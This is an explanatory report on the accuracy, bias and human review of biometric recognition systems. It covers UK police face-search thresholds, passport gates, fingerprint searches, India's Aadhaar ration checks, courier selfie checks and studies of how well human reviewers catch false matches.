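British police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the laboratory's report became public. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes their response, based on internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council restored the old threshold the following month.

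The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had reduced the differences by race, age and gender. But it also recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and the forces' complaint that a "once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the council, defended the decision in a statement that DESIblitz published. She said the council had not taken it lightly and wanted to protect the public from people who could cause harm, and she pointed to the training and guidance it had reissued.

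The case for the lower threshold relies heavily on human review. According to the Home Office, a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match and then seek other evidence. If they reliably reject the false candidates, a low threshold takes more of their time but does little harm to anyone else. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results cannot show whether human review works.

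Pete Fussey, a professor who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and said that false matches also waste police time. The association of elected commissioners who oversee police forces said that the safeguards had been inadequate and that it was luck that no harm had come to light (APCC, 2025). According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

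The fall from 56 to 14 percent does not settle the argument, because the figures count correct and false matches together. Suppose that the higher threshold was 0.90 and that police pictures were as good as those in the test. Almost all of the 14 matches per 100 searches would then be correct. That threshold finds about 92 percent of people who have a record, so about 15 of the 100 searches would have been for people with a record. On these assumptions, about 41 of the earlier 56 matches were false, and police lost only about one correct match per 100 searches.

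The loss could be much greater with poor pictures, because many correct matches would score below 0.90. The forces could then be right that the change lost them real suspects. Inspectors later found police users submitting pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. To decide between the two accounts, the council would have had to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count how many were correct. The published reports mention no such count.

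The public does not know the current threshold either. The Home Office and the council refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey. However, the Home Office's *Summary* states that the algorithm returns the right record in over 99 percent of mated searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups were also large.

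Outside oversight of the decision came late. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published the report in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

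### Would the replacement algorithm end the problem?

The Home Office's response to the bias is a new algorithm made by Idemia. In December 2025 it said it had bought the algorithm, would test it in police use early in 2026 and expected to put it into operation that year. Nothing published by mid-November 2026 confirms that this has happened. According to Bot Mutiny, the police inspectorate's report that month found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

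Police do not seem to have returned to the stricter setting. CaraComp, citing the inspectorate, reports that 74 percent of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. The council's figures of 56 and 14 percent may count searches slightly differently, but 74 percent is far above the 14 percent reported for the stricter setting.

In the laboratory's test, the new algorithm made no errors at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981, so no group fared worse than another. Outside that range, some differences reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, 5 percent of searches for people with no record in the database returned someone else's record. The rate was 8.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8 percent for those over 41. At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm returned the right record for 98.3 percent of Asian men and 90.2 percent of Black women.

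A fair comparison of the two products requires settings with similar overall error rates. At a threshold of 2,212, the Idemia algorithm returned a stranger in 2.0 percent of non-mated searches. The rate was 3.8 percent for Black women and 1.1 percent for White women, a difference that chance could explain. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec algorithm had an overall rate of 2.7 percent, with 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.1 percent for White women. The newer Idemia algorithm therefore seems to treat groups more equally, even at a setting where it makes mistakes.

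Police may not be able to run it without errors on the whole database. The error-free range comes from this one test, and new pictures could narrow or eliminate it. A result of zero in 3,914 searches is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08 percent, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. If the rate is 0.08 percent with 180,000 records, the formula gives about 8 percent with 19 million. The uncertainty is greater because the same 401 people appear in all the searches. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores can shift with picture quality, so police would need to test their chosen threshold on real CCTV pictures and a gallery of realistic size.

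### What the threshold does to live cameras

Even a very low false positive rate can produce a large share of wrong alerts, because hardly anyone who walks past a live camera is on the watchlist. Mansfield measured the rate for the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. In July and August 2022, volunteers walked past police cameras among the public at five deployments in London and Cardiff. The testers later ran the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 images.

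At the default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised volunteers on the watchlist in 89 percent of their passes. When the volunteers were not on the watchlist, it falsely matched them in 0.3 percent of passes. No Metropolitan Police watchlist had yet reached 10,000 images, so Mansfield scaled the false match rate down to a watchlist of that size to get 0.017 percent, or about one false alert per 6,000 people. This much-quoted figure is an estimate from the 12 false matches mentioned earlier.

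Suppose that 60,000 people walk past cameras that use a watchlist of 10,000, and one in 6,000 causes a false alert, which makes 10 false alerts. If 20 wanted people also walk past and the system detects 18 of them, police receive 28 alerts, of which 10 are wrong. An officer who receives an alert therefore has to allow for a 36 percent chance that it is wrong, even though any given passer-by is very unlikely to cause a false alert. If only two wanted people walk past and the system detects both, 10 of the 12 alerts are wrong, with the same software and threshold.

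Suppose police lower the threshold to 0.56. In Mansfield's test, the software recognised 94 percent of the volunteers on the watchlist at this threshold, with slightly stricter settings for detecting faces, and the estimated false alert rate rose to 0.065 percent. In the first example, police would detect 19 of the 20 wanted people instead of 18, but receive 39 false alerts instead of 10, so two in three alerts would be wrong. At 0.64, the software made no false matches in the test but recognised only 79 percent of the volunteers, so police would detect about 16 of the 20 wanted people.

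The lower thresholds also made the false matches more unequal. At 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 White, although White volunteers accounted for 45 percent of the passes. At 0.60, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance and judged the system equitable. But that finding is based on only seven people, none of them White, so it is weak evidence of equal treatment.

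Mansfield also estimated the rates for a watchlist of 10,000 people whose demographic make-up matched that of people arrested by the Metropolitan Police, this time using scores from still photographs. At a threshold of 0.56, a false alert would occur for about one in 920 Black women and one in 5,800 White men. At 0.60, the rates would fall to about one in 4,700 for Black women and less than one in 10,000 for White men. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible.

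Police now use live cameras far more than they did at the time of that test. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using them, according to POST. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) reports that police had scanned 13.3 million faces by late September 2025, more than three-quarters of them since the start of 2024. Alerts had led to an arrest or other enforcement action 2,655 times, or about once for every 5,000 faces. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its use of live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

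A recent Australian trial had a much lower rate of false alerts than Mansfield's estimate. Bot Mutiny, drawing on the Guardian, reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, or about one per 153,000 faces. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the error rate, which depends heavily on whether the errors are divided by faces scanned or by alerts. If there were 122 correct alerts, one for each arrest, then 9 of 131 alerts, or about 7 percent, were wrong. The share would be smaller if other correct alerts did not lead to an arrest.

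Trials of this kind also don't count one of the two errors, the wanted people the system misses. Mansfield could measure misses because each volunteer wore a numbered badge, which staff scanned before every pass. In an ordinary crowd, nobody knows how many wanted people walk past the cameras unrecognised. Police who raise the threshold can therefore see false alerts fall, but can't see how many more people they miss.

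## Where do biometric systems already decide without a person?

In five uses, a biometric score can take effect before anyone has looked at the case: unlocking a phone, opening a passport gate, searching a fingerprint database, collecting food rations in India and logging in to a delivery app. All these systems sometimes fail to recognise the right person, and the harm depends less on how often this happens than on what the rejected person can do next. Live police cameras work differently, because an officer who receives an alert still decides whether to stop anyone.

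### Phones and passport gates

A phone decides only whether to unlock, and its owner bears the consequences of either error. An owner it rejects has to type a passcode, and a stranger it accepts can read what is on the phone. Noyes and Hill, in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, give phone unlocking as an example of a task that an algorithm can do with a high degree of autonomy. They add that systems for security and policing generally involve a person as well.

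A phone also has better stored records than most systems. The National Research Council calls a system "closed" if it uses only samples it collected itself. A phone is closed in this sense, and an owner it often rejects can enrol again. A passport gate is open, because it depends on a photograph that the traveller gave to a passport office, perhaps years earlier.

The gate first checks that the passport's chip is genuine and agrees with the personal details in the passport. It then compares a live picture of the traveller with the picture on the chip, and may also search a watchlist. If the faces match and nothing else is wrong, the gate opens. If they do not match, or the system runs out of time, the traveller goes to an officer. Noyes and Hill report that Frontex, the European Union's border agency, says a gate should accept no more than 0.1 percent of impostors and reject no more than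 5 percent of genuine travellers.

Suppose 100,000 travellers use gates that only just meet these limits, and 20 of them carry someone else's passport. The gates send about 5,000 genuine travellers to an officer. They let through an expected 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 impostors, or one for every 50 groups of 100,000 travellers. This assumes impostors pick a passport at random. Someone who borrows or buys a passport will look for a photograph that resembles them, and systems are much worse at telling similar faces apart, as Geradts found with simulated twins.

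Officers do not routinely check the travellers whom an ePassport gate accepts, so Britain has staff supervise the gates. In 2023 its Border Force ran 293 gates at 21 ports of entry (Neal, 2024, *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*). A monitoring officer watches the gates on screens, and a referrals officer deals with the people they turn away. Both must be present for the gates to open (Neal, 2022, *An inspection of ePassport gates*). Guidance recommends that nobody monitor for more than 30 minutes without a break, and sets a limit of one hour.

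Staff told inspectors during the first inspection that shifts of two or three hours were not uncommon. The Home Office reissued its instructions and considered the matter closed, but in 2023 inspectors again saw officers monitoring for three times as long as recommended. At Heathrow, referrals desks stood empty for a significant time. Neal concluded that the protection of the border was "neither effective nor efficient". Even a fresh and attentive supervisor might miss a good impostor, and researchers have studied this possibility by simulating the job.

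The Home Office records passengers whom a gate lets through in error. Neal found that such cases were rare and that most resulted from a gate failure. This is weak evidence about false matches, because the record includes only errors that somebody noticed. An impostor who got through with a borrowed passport would not normally appear in it.

Recent American figures cover the opposite error. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security published tests of its face recognition systems on volunteers. Traveller identity checks worked more than 99 percent of the time on average, according to *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* (Petersen, 2025). MeriTalk, a trade publication, gives success rates in the border tests of 98 percent for people with darker skin and more than 99 percent for people with lighter skin. At the touchless portals of Global Entry, a scheme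 for pre-approved travellers, the rate was 97 percent for people aged 18 to 30 and above 99 percent for other ages. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* notes that no demographic group fell below 97 percent in the border tests.

These rates are well within the Frontex limit for false rejections, but at 97 percent, 30 in every 1,000 young travellers need another check, compared with fewer than 10 in every 1,000 older ones. The figures count people whom the system recognised, so they do not measure how many impostors it would accept.

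In Britain, many travellers are referred to an officer because Home Office records still show an old immigration application, not because of a face recognition error. Some of them have since received permission to stay. These referrals add to the work of the officers who are supposed to detect impostors.

A gate can also match a face correctly and still miss something an officer might have noticed. Charities told the British inspectors that gates make it harder to spot vulnerable passengers, such as trafficked children. At Glasgow, officers had found potential victims of modern slavery by closing the gates for certain "high risk" flights and examining every passenger themselves.

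### Lights-out fingerprint searches

A fingerprint search is called "lights-out" when it runs from the probe to the result without an examiner, as it could in a dark, empty office. According to the National Research Council, an identification search can end with the system reporting the top match above a threshold or with a human examiner judging all the matches. A lights-out system can combine the two by using two thresholds. It accepts a match that scores above the upper threshold, reports no match if nothing reaches the lower one, and sends anything in between to an examiner.

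Suppose that a police force searches the fingerprints of 10,000 people it has arrested. In 6,000 searches the top score is above the upper threshold, in 3,700 it is below the lower one, and in 300 it falls between them. Examiners judge only those 300 cases. If the force raises the upper threshold, the system makes fewer false matches on its own, but examiners have more cases to judge. If there were only one threshold, raising it would make the system miss more people who are in the database. The second threshold avoids those extra misses, provided that the examiners recognise the correct matches they receive.

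A false match in a fingerprint search after an arrest can attach a stranger's criminal record to the person arrested. A false non-match can let a wanted person pass under a new name, and no examiner will look at the case because the system reports no record. The person arrested may want the search to miss their record, so cooperation cannot explain why fingerprint searches suit automation.

Control over the samples is a better explanation. The National Research Council notes that police booking a suspect can control sample quality more closely than most other users of biometrics can. An officer can supervise the capture, retake a bad print and record all ten fingers. A crime-scene mark may be a smudged print of part of one finger, and nobody can retake it. A police force can therefore reasonably automate searches of prints taken in custody while sending crime-scene marks to an examiner.

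If someone disputes a match made in custody, the police can take the prints again, and an examiner can compare the minutiae in both sets. This helps only if someone raises a doubt. To learn how often its automatic matches are wrong, a police force would need examiners to check a sample of them.

### Fingerprints for food rations in India

India's Public Distribution System provides subsidised food to about 800 million people through local dealers. Many recipients must prove their identity with Aadhaar, a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. About 1.34 billion people have an Aadhaar number, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (2026). At the ration shop, a machine compares the customer's fingerprint with the Aadhaar record. A false match could let someone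 collect food meant for another household, a loss to that household or the government. A false non-match can leave an entitled household without its food.

Reported failure rates vary by place and by what the researchers counted. Singh and Chhatre (2019) report in *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* that 2.5 percent of ration cards in Andhra Pradesh, or 94,030 cards, failed authentication in December 2017. Biometric mismatches caused 92 percent of the failures. Singh and Chhatre (2018) report in *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* that the rate in Delhi was 1.3 percent of active cards in March 2018.

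Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* reports a higher national failure rate of 6.5 percent, or about 20.3 million of 312 million biometric checks each month. That figure covers banking and other services as well as welfare. It also counts attempts rather than people, so someone who succeeds on the third try adds two failures but still gets the service.

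The best evidence on how such checks affect people comes from the state of Jharkhand. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) found in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* that corruption fell during the reforms there, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point. The two results come from different stages of the reforms, and economists still disagree about how to interpret them.

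In the first stage, the state put electronic machines in ration shops, told households to link their ration cards to Aadhaar, and required a fingerprint at every collection. It introduced the system in 132 sub-districts in random order, starting with 87, so the researchers could compare those 87 with the ones still waiting. Their sample represented 15.1 million people. They measured leakage, the gap between the grain the government sent to dealers and the grain households reported receiving.

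*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, reports that the fingerprint checks did not reduce leakage. The checks increased exclusion by 2.4 percent, mostly among households that had not linked their cards, and people made more wasted trips to the shop. Leakage did not fall partly because the government kept sending each dealer the full amount of grain, whatever the machine had recorded.

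A second reason is that impostors were not the main problem. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in an article also titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, point out that at most 3 percent of ration cards in the study were fake, while leakage was about 20 percent. Many dealers gave genuine customers less than their entitlement, which a fingerprint check cannot detect.

In July 2017 the state began a second stage, called reconciliation. It used the fingerprint records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have, and cut the next delivery by that amount. Deliveries fell sharply. In the first month, 66 percent of the reduction came from lower leakage and 34 percent from food that households no longer received. Over all four months, the shares were 51 and 49 percent. Complaints from dealers and recipients mounted, and the state suspended the policy after those four months.

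Drèze and colleagues call the episode "pain without gain". They argue that the reduction in leakage did not come from the randomised part of the study, soon faded, and was a one-off recovery of old losses. According to the records, the average dealer in the areas that went first had more than 7,700 kilograms of undistributed grain, about a month's supply, but many dealers had already disposed of some or all of it. When the state withheld new deliveries, some dealers passed the shortage on to their customers.

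Muralidharan and colleagues accept that they should have told the public which results came from the randomised experiment. They still defend the finding on leakage. Deliveries and leakage fell abruptly when reconciliation began, while sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no such fall. The change was also larger in areas that had been randomly chosen to get the machines earlier. They estimate that if the state had ignored old stocks and started every dealer from zero, leakage would have fallen without significant harm to recipients. Drèze and colleagues call this estimate very speculative.

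The evidence that reconciliation briefly reduced leakage is strong, because critics offer no other explanation for the timing. The evidence for a lasting benefit is much weaker, because the state stopped it so soon and the study did not cover the policy's return in August 2018. Both sides agree that fingerprint checks alone produced no savings and did some harm.

Reconciliation may also have removed an informal fallback. Drèze and colleagues give the example of a widow whose worn fingerprints the machine cannot read. Before reconciliation, a dealer could give her rice anyway without losing any himself. Afterwards, the state would count rice he handed over without a fingerprint as still in his stock and deduct it from his next delivery, which gave him a reason to refuse her when the machine could not read her fingerprints.

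India's Aadhaar Act forbids denying benefits to eligible people who cannot authenticate and provides for other means of identification, as Construction World's *UIDAI Strengthens Aadhaar Authentication And Infrastructure* explains. These protections do not always help in practice. Members of a parliamentary committee warned in 2025 that failed checks could exclude eligible people, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*. The Wire's *Digital exclusion* describes Sukra Oram, an 82-year-old whose hands had changed with age so that biometric authentication no longer worked. Oram lost benefits and died without recovering them.

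### From fingerprints to faces

India has since extended compulsory checks to faces. Since 1 July 2025, pregnant women and new mothers have had to undergo face recognition to collect take-home rations, according to Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*. A worker at a village childcare centre photographs the woman with a smartphone, and an app compares the picture with her Aadhaar photograph.

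For *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, Rizwan (2026) spoke to women whom the facial recognition app had failed to match. One, in Bihar, was nine months pregnant and anaemic. She had gone without rations for four months because she no longer looked like a photograph taken before her marriage. She had travelled to a government office twice to update the photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down. The ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested the system on pregnant women before it was introduced.

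By the end of 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people, or 59 percent, had received rations through face recognition, according to government figures that Rizwan cites. The others include people whom the app did not reject. Some women never reached the face check because the system sent a one-time password to phones their husbands had taken to distant workplaces. Some centres in Jharkhand had no food to distribute.

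The official rate was much higher by June 2026. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 97.87 percent of about 43.7 million active recipients had completed the identity check and face match, leaving 932,322 who had not. In the state of Arunachal Pradesh, the rate was only 75 percent. The ministry says each person has to match only once, and a woman who cannot come to the centre can nominate someone else to collect her food. When members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all, the ministry did not give a number.

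The higher rate does not prove that the app recognises women better. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors often instructed them to delete women who repeatedly failed the check and to enrol others who could pass it. Each such deletion raises the match rate and cuts a woman off from food. No one can tell from the official figures how common the practice was. In February 2026 an update allowed workers to upload other identity documents for pregnant women and new mothers, but a supervisor must approve them first.

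Pensioners in Rajasthan who do not provide face data receive no pension, according to the Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026).

### Selfie checks on couriers

Delivery companies use selfies to check that the person working is the account holder. A false match lets someone the company has not approved turn up at a customer's door, while a false non-match stops a courier from earning. Much like someone unlocking a phone, the courier uses a phone at close range and wants to be recognised. But the company controls the account, and the courier cannot type a passcode instead.

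Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier in Oxfordshire, began working for Uber Eats in November 2019. The BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that the app did not regularly ask him for selfies at first, but that the checks became more frequent. According to Eastern Eye's *Uber Eats driver gets payout over racially-biased face scans*, he said that his appearance had not changed, but the app repeatedly asked for new pictures because it did not recognise him. In 2021 Uber Eats told him that after "careful consideration" it would remove his account because of "continued mismatches".

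Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. Uber Eats asked the employment tribunal to strike it out, but the judge refused, according to Personnel Today, a magazine for human resources managers. A union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, helped pay for the case, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum in 2024, before a planned 17-day hearing. The EHRC's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* records that Uber Eats did not admit liability. The company had given Manjang his account back before the settlement.

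Uber said its checks include "robust human review", so that it does not make decisions about someone's livelihood "in a vacuum, without oversight". It also denied that automated face verification was the reason Manjang temporarily lost access, according to The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*. But Personnel Today reports that Uber Eats had not told him about the process that led to his suspension or given him an effective way to challenge it.

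The case settled, so no tribunal decided which account was right. It is still unclear whether a person compared Manjang's photographs and, if so, what that person could see and whether they had the authority to overrule the software. The case does not establish that an algorithm removed him on its own. But a person's involvement may do little to help a courier who cannot find out who made the decision or respond to it.

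### When is an automatic refusal tolerable?

Whether a biometric system is tolerable or harmful depends on what happens to the people it wrongly rejects, as well as on how often it fails. Frontex allows passport gates to reject 5 percent of genuine travellers, twice the share of ration cards that failed in Andhra Pradesh. But a rejected traveller can walk to a nearby desk, where an officer can admit them within minutes, while a household rejected at the ration shop may have to return another day or go without food that month.

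The alternative also has to work for the people who need it. Singh and Chhatre found that in Delhi, the one-time passwords that could replace a biometric check failed 18 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for fingerprints. A password sent to a phone is little use to a woman whose husband has the phone. The person in charge of the alternative must also be free to use it. A border officer's job is to resolve mismatches, but ration dealers who gave food without a fingerprint were penalised under reconciliation.

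Some outcomes are much easier to reverse than others. A phone's owner can unlock it a moment later, and Uber Eats could restore Manjang's account, though it could not give back the time he had lost. A late ration cannot undo months of poor nutrition during pregnancy. A refusal at a passport gate is easy to correct, but the authorities may never discover a false match once the impostor has left the airport.

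A cooperative user helps to produce a good image, but the match also depends on the stored record. The women in Bihar removed their headscarves, wiped away sweat and moved into better light, yet the app compared them with old photographs. A phone's owner can replace the stored record in a minute, but a person with worn fingerprints may have nothing better to enrol, however good the sensor is.

Muralidharan and colleagues give most weight to a system's purpose and the fallback it allows. They had earlier studied biometric smartcards for wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, where leakage fell and recipients had a better experience. The government there aimed to improve the service, and it let officials override failed checks generously. In Jharkhand the main aim was to save money, and in practice officials had no such override. The two programmes differed in other ways, and nobody assigned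 the overrides at random, so the comparison cannot prove that the overrides made the difference. It does show that biometric checks can reduce corruption without excluding people entitled to help.

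## How accurate are the people who check matches?

When a passport gate rejects a traveller, an officer has to judge whether the traveller is the person in the photograph. A police operator reviewing a candidate list has to notice when the top candidate is the wrong person. Both are comparing the faces of people they have never met. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) reports that the average person gets 10 to 30 percent of such comparisons wrong, depending on the test. Individual accuracy ranges from barely better than guessing to almost perfect.

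### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

Someone who knows a face has seen it in different light, at different angles and perhaps at different ages, and has learned which changes to ignore. A reviewer has only two pictures, so if the nose looks narrower in one, the reviewer has to decide whether the camera caused the difference or the pictures show different people.

Two standard tests described in *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) show how much accuracy depends on the pictures. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people compared sharp frontal photographs and were right 89.9 percent of the time. The photographs in each matching pair were taken with two different cameras in a single session. In the Kent Face Matching Test, 60 untrained people compared a passport-style photograph with a student card photograph, taken 8.8 months apart on average,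 and were right 66 percent of the time. The designers of both tests chose similar-looking people for the non-matching pairs, but the Kent pictures also varied in pose, lighting and expression.

Most people judge a face by its overall impression, which takes no training and works well for friends and relatives. With strangers, according to Merino and colleagues, people rely more on the hair, the ears and the outline of the head than on the eyes, nose and mouth. They can therefore mistake one person with two different haircuts for two people, or confuse two people whose haircuts are similar.

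Facial examiners learn to set aside their overall impression and compare one feature at a time, such as the shape of an ear or the line of the nostrils. They ask whether each difference could come from the picture or must come from the face. Edakoth and colleagues note that many organisations use reviewers with no formal training in this method, or do not give them enough time to apply it.

### Passport officers who did no better than students

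*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the first test of people reviewing realistic candidate lists. Australia's passport office searches its records for each applicant's face, to find people who already hold a passport under another name. The researchers ran such searches on a database of more than a million passport pictures and showed participants each applicant's picture with eight candidates. Half the lists included an earlier picture of the applicant, which for adults was 9.7 years old on average. Participants had to say whether the applicant was in the list and, if so, in which picture.

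In the first experiment, 36 students answered only 45.1 percent of the lists for adults correctly. They did worse with adolescents (41.1 percent) and children (39.0 percent), whose faces change faster. Each list had nine possible answers, so these scores are far better than random guessing. But a participant who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent without detecting any fraud.

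In the second experiment, three groups had up to 18 seconds for each list. The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists at work were right 48.1 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for the 48 untrained people. The officers checked about 60 lists a day and had worked at the passport office for 8.2 years on average, but those with longer service were no more accurate. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Years of practice may not improve accuracy if nobody tells reviewers which of their decisions were wrong.

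Seven facial examiners from the same office did much better, scoring 69.1 percent. They missed applicants who were on the list about as often as the others did, but they picked the wrong person less often. White and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which examiners' advantage was greatest when they had more time, and in which turning the pictures upside down reduced their accuracy less than it reduced students'. An upside-down face is hard to take in as a whole, so this fits the idea that examiners rely more on separate features.

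It is unclear why the examiners did better. They had more training than the other staff, but they also worked in a specialist team where they could discuss cases and learn from feedback. People with a talent for the work may also have been more likely to stay in it. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because there were only seven examiners.

The test may also have been easier than the real job because half its lists contained the applicant, whereas White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. In laboratory tests of identity checks, people were worse at detecting mismatches when only one pair in ten was a mismatch. A reviewer who almost never sees a fraud or a false match may therefore do worse than someone who sees them often in an experiment.

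### Specialists and algorithms on the same pictures

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared people and machines on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The participants included facial examiners; facial reviewers, who are trained to make quicker and less rigorous comparisons; and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Fingerprint examiners and students were the comparison groups.

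Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "different people" to "same person". The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen mated pair is rated higher than a randomly chosen non-mated pair, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Group or algorithm | Number tested | AUC (median for groups) |
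|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm of 2017 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Other algorithm of 2017 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Algorithm of 2016 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Algorithm of 2015 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The students took the test in one sitting, while the other groups had three months and could use image software, so the extra time and tools may explain part of the gap between students and specialists. But the fingerprint examiners also had three months and did worse than all three groups of face specialists, so time and forensic training in general cannot explain the whole difference. The differences among the three specialist groups were not statistically significant.

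Job title did not guarantee accuracy. At least one person in each specialist group scored below the median student, and at least one person in every group except the students made no errors. But examiners rarely gave the highest "same person" rating wrongly, assigning it to only 0.9 percent of the pairs that showed different people.

Averaging the ratings of several people who worked separately reduced errors. With four examiners, or three super-recognisers, the median AUC reached 1. Averaging ten students' ratings gave only 0.88, less than a typical examiner alone. Averaging one examiner with the best algorithm also gave a median of 1, better than averaging two examiners. This suggests that people and algorithms make different mistakes. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) adds that a person who is somewhat less accurate than the machine can improve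 the average, but one who is much less accurate usually makes it worse. In ordinary review, the person's answer replaces the machine's instead of being averaged with it.

Algorithms have improved a lot since 2018. In *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*, Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues (2023) tested commercial systems from Idemia and Rank One Computing on the same 20 pairs, and neither system made an error. Untrained people in that study had a median AUC of 0.60. On clear frontal photographs, the person who checks a match is now usually less accurate than the system that reported it.

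### Can reviewers catch the machine's false matches?

An algorithm that is more accurate than its reviewers on average may still make errors that they can catch. To find out, researchers have to test people on the pairs that the algorithm gets wrong. Edakoth and colleagues did this in 2026 with 801 people who had no training in comparing faces. They used the four commercial algorithms mentioned earlier, with thresholds set to equal false match rates.

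Each reviewer judged 12 pairs of clear passport-style photographs selected with one of the algorithms. Three pairs were true matches and nine were false matches, three from each of three levels of strictness. False matches at the loosest level scored between the thresholds for false match rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Those at the strictest level scored between the thresholds for one in 100,000 and one in a million. The reviewers had no time limit and did not see the algorithm's result. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different people".

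| Level | False match rates at its two ends | False matches that reviewers accepted | Range across the four algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 6–11% |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 10–11% |
| Strictest | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 16–29% |

The paper gives the overall figures for the loosest and strictest levels directly, and the other figures follow from its measures of sensitivity and bias. By those measures, reviewers detected 91.5 percent of the false matches at the loosest level and 79 percent at the strictest. The paper's discussion overstates this fall when it says that detection "dropped by more than half". The share of false matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled, from 8.5 percent to 21 percent.

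The reviewers did worse with true matches and recognised only 67 percent of them. A low figure could mean that they could not tell the pairs apart, or merely that they preferred to answer "different". The study separates these explanations with a measure called sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0. A reviewer who accepts true and false matches at the same rate has a sensitivity of 0, however cautious they are. Sensitivity was 1.81 at the loosest level, 1.70 at the middle one and 1.24 at the strictest. The reviewers leaned towards answering "different", but the false matches at the strictest level were also harder to tell from true ones.

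### What this would mean for 1,000 matches

Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 10 are false, and the reviewers perform as they did at the strictest level. They would reject about 8 of the 10 false matches (79 percent) and about 327 of the 990 true ones (33 percent). About 0.3 percent of the matches they accepted would be false, compared with 1 percent before the review. But they would reject about 41 true matches for every false one they caught. Each true match rejected would mean a lost lead in a police search, or a person sent away without food at a ration shop.

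These numbers only illustrate the problem, because the study chose the hardest pairs of both kinds. Its false matches were the highest-scoring ones at each level, and its true matches were the lowest-scoring ones above the strictest threshold. Most true matches in ordinary use would be easier to recognise. The test used only 39 distinct pairs. Three-quarters of the pairs each person saw were false matches, which may have encouraged people to answer "different". An organisation might also send an uncertain case to a second reviewer instead of rejecting it.

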